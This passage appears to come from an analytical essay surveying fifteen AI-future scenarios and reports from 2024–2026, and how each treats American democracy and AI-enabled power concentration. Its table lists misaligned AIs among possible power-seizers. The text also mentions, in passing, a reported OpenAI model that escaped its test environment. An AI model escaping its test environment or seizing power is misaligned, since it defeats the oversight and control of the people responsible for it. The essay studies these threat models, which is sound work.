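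The newest text, *Paths to extreme power concentration* by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The author says all these numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model that is also based on gut estimates.

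| Date | Text | Treatment of American democracy | Who could seize power | What is meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | Assumed openly | The head of an AI company | The Constitution, and officers who refuse illegal orders |
| January 2025 | Kulveit and colleagues | Changed by AI | Nobody in particular | Nothing that exists yet |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Changed by AI, though the plot quietly relies on courts and Congress in 2027 | Committee members, or the AIs | A divided committee that fears exposure |
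| April 2025 | Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* | Changed by AI | A president, a company head or a general | Legal rules, audits and shared access to AI |
| July 2025 | Centre for Future Generations | Mostly not mentioned | No American official | Nothing |
| October 2025 | Kastner's story | Changed by AI | A chief executive | Outside monitoring, which comes too late |
| October 2025 | Rozenshtein's lecture | Changed by AI | A president | AI trained to follow the law, among other reforms |
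| December 2025 | Hadshar's interview | Changed by AI | A few very rich people | Competition between AI companies |
| January 2026 | Veld's variant of *AI 2027* | Mostly not mentioned | Misaligned AIs | Rival companies and a second committee |
| 2026 | O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter | Already weakened, and then changed further by AI | A president | Congress, the courts and law-following AI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, *2028* | Not mentioned | The Chinese Communist Party | Export controls |
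| June 2026 | Government Office for Science | Not mentioned | Nobody | Nothing |
| July 2026 | AI Futures Project, *Plan A* | Assumed openly | Whoever controls the first superintelligence | Published research and dozens of competing companies |
| August 2026 | Ball's essay | Changed by AI | Rulers who no longer need anyone's cooperation | Institutions that someone has still to design |
| November 2026 | nonplus | Changed by AI | Mostly heads of government | The government, in the case of a company head |

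Writers who assume a working constitution became, if anything, more common as the ratings fell. Six of the eight texts in the table from before 2026 describe AI damaging self-government. Only three of the seven from 2026 describe American democracy as damaged, whether by AI or by what came before it.

The kind of person cast as the threat has changed more clearly. Aschenbrenner feared a company chief executive and trusted the government to restrain one. The Forethought report treated presidents, company heads and generals as equally worth studying. Since October 2025, three texts have focused on a president or other head of government, although Kastner wrote about a company chief executive in the same month that the first of them appeared.

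### Politics, AI progress or different authors

The dates of the early texts suggest that alarm at the events of 2025 and 2026 did not prompt them. Kulveit and colleagues published in the month Trump returned to office. *AI 2027* and the Forethought report followed less than three months later, and the tabletop exercises for *AI 2027* had already taken place. Much of the thinking in all three must predate anything in the second term that they could have reacted to.

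The lawyers come closest to explicitly attributing their assumptions to political events. In 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter start from a low view of American democracy, which they connect to recent mass firings and prosecutions. Rozenshtein had also cited current events in his lecture the year before, but only as examples. His main argument, about how little one person can supervise, would have been just as strong under any recent president.

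Other authors give AI as the reason, when they give one. Ball cites the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and sets partisan politics aside. In *Plan A*, according to Astral Codex Ten, several "Mythos moments" convince the American government that AI is spiralling out of control. The name presumably comes from Anthropic's Mythos models, so a real AI event influenced the plot. In its introduction to the scenario, the AI Futures Project says it was motivated by the dangers of the AI race, and does not mention anything an American president has done.

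Kokotajlo and Larsen helped write both *AI 2027* and *Plan A*, so comparing the two is a fairer test than comparing scenarios by different people. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the White House shares power with a committee that might end democracy. *Plan A* appeared fifteen months later, after V-Dem had recorded the largest fall in democracy in American history, yet it portrays the president as a wise statesman. Someone following the political news would have expected the opposite. The change makes sense because *AI 2027* is a forecast, while *Plan A* is a recommendation that needs somebody in office to carry it out.

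Most of the remaining differences come from who wrote the texts. Those that leave out American politics come from a company that needs support from both parties, a foreign government, a European think tank and a writer mainly interested in competing AIs. Those that put a president at the centre come mostly from lawyers who study executive power and from people around Forethought, which studies coups.

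Political events may have shaped scenarios whose authors don't mention them. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher complains that the discussion of AI policy has "rapidly become politically coded", and urges readers not to adopt either party's programme whole. A writer who shares that worry and wants readers in both parties might well change an assumption because of the news and never say so. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that few authors attribute their changes to politics than the claim that politics had little effect.

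Fifteen texts are also too few to support much of a trend. Four come from the AI Futures Project, three from Forethought or its newsletter, and two involve Rozenshtein, and many of the writers read and comment on each other's drafts. Several texts are essays or reports with only a few lines of story. Someone else could reasonably classify a few of the fifteen differently, and reclassifying two or three would erase the difference between the earlier and later groups. The selection is probably also skewed toward texts about AI and dictatorship, which are easy to find for a comparison like this one. Dozens of business or military scenarios may assume a working constitution without using any words that would bring them up in a search.

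### Too much alarm or too little

Some argue that writers on AI now overreact to a single administration. The evidence in November favored this view. Lee's "falsifiable optimism" was not falsified, the experts' ratings had already been rising since April 2025, and the forecasters' threat index had fallen. In *Don't discount American democracy's resilience*, Silver objects to constant claims that the country has crossed into authoritarianism and points to the popularity of its democratic tradition. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, before most of the events in *Plan A* or Hadshar's Project Fortress. An AI regulator designed around one president's faults could serve the country badly under later presidents.

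This criticism applies to few of the scenarios, though. Of the fifteen texts, only the two by lawyers give much weight to what the administration has done. Anthropic praises the administration, and most of the other texts could describe any president. The legal changes will also outlast this president, since *Trump v. Slaughter* gives the same removal power to a Democrat who takes office in 2029.

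The opposite complaint is that scenario authors still understate the problem. Friedman writes that *Plan A* reduces American politics to an alarmed president who chooses a strategy. The surveyed experts put the chance of unfair elections or worse by 2032 at 35 per cent. Even if the true risk is half that, a set of ten endings that reflected it would include one or two in which American voters could no longer easily remove their leaders. In none of the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings do American officials bring this about. The Centre was not trying to represent probabilities, and it published a year before the survey, but the British government's set came out in June 2026 and has the same gap.

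This second complaint is better supported than the first, but the midterms call for one correction. They make it harder to believe a scenario in which American elections stop mattering by 2027, though they cast much less doubt on one in which a president who has lost Congress governs through agencies, emergency powers and AI companies that are reluctant to refuse.

One assumption in *AI 2027* now looks more plausible. Its fair election depends on officials fearing what Congress would do if it found out they had interfered. That was generous in April 2025, because the president's party held both houses. From January 2027, the committees that could issue subpoenas will have chairs from the other party.
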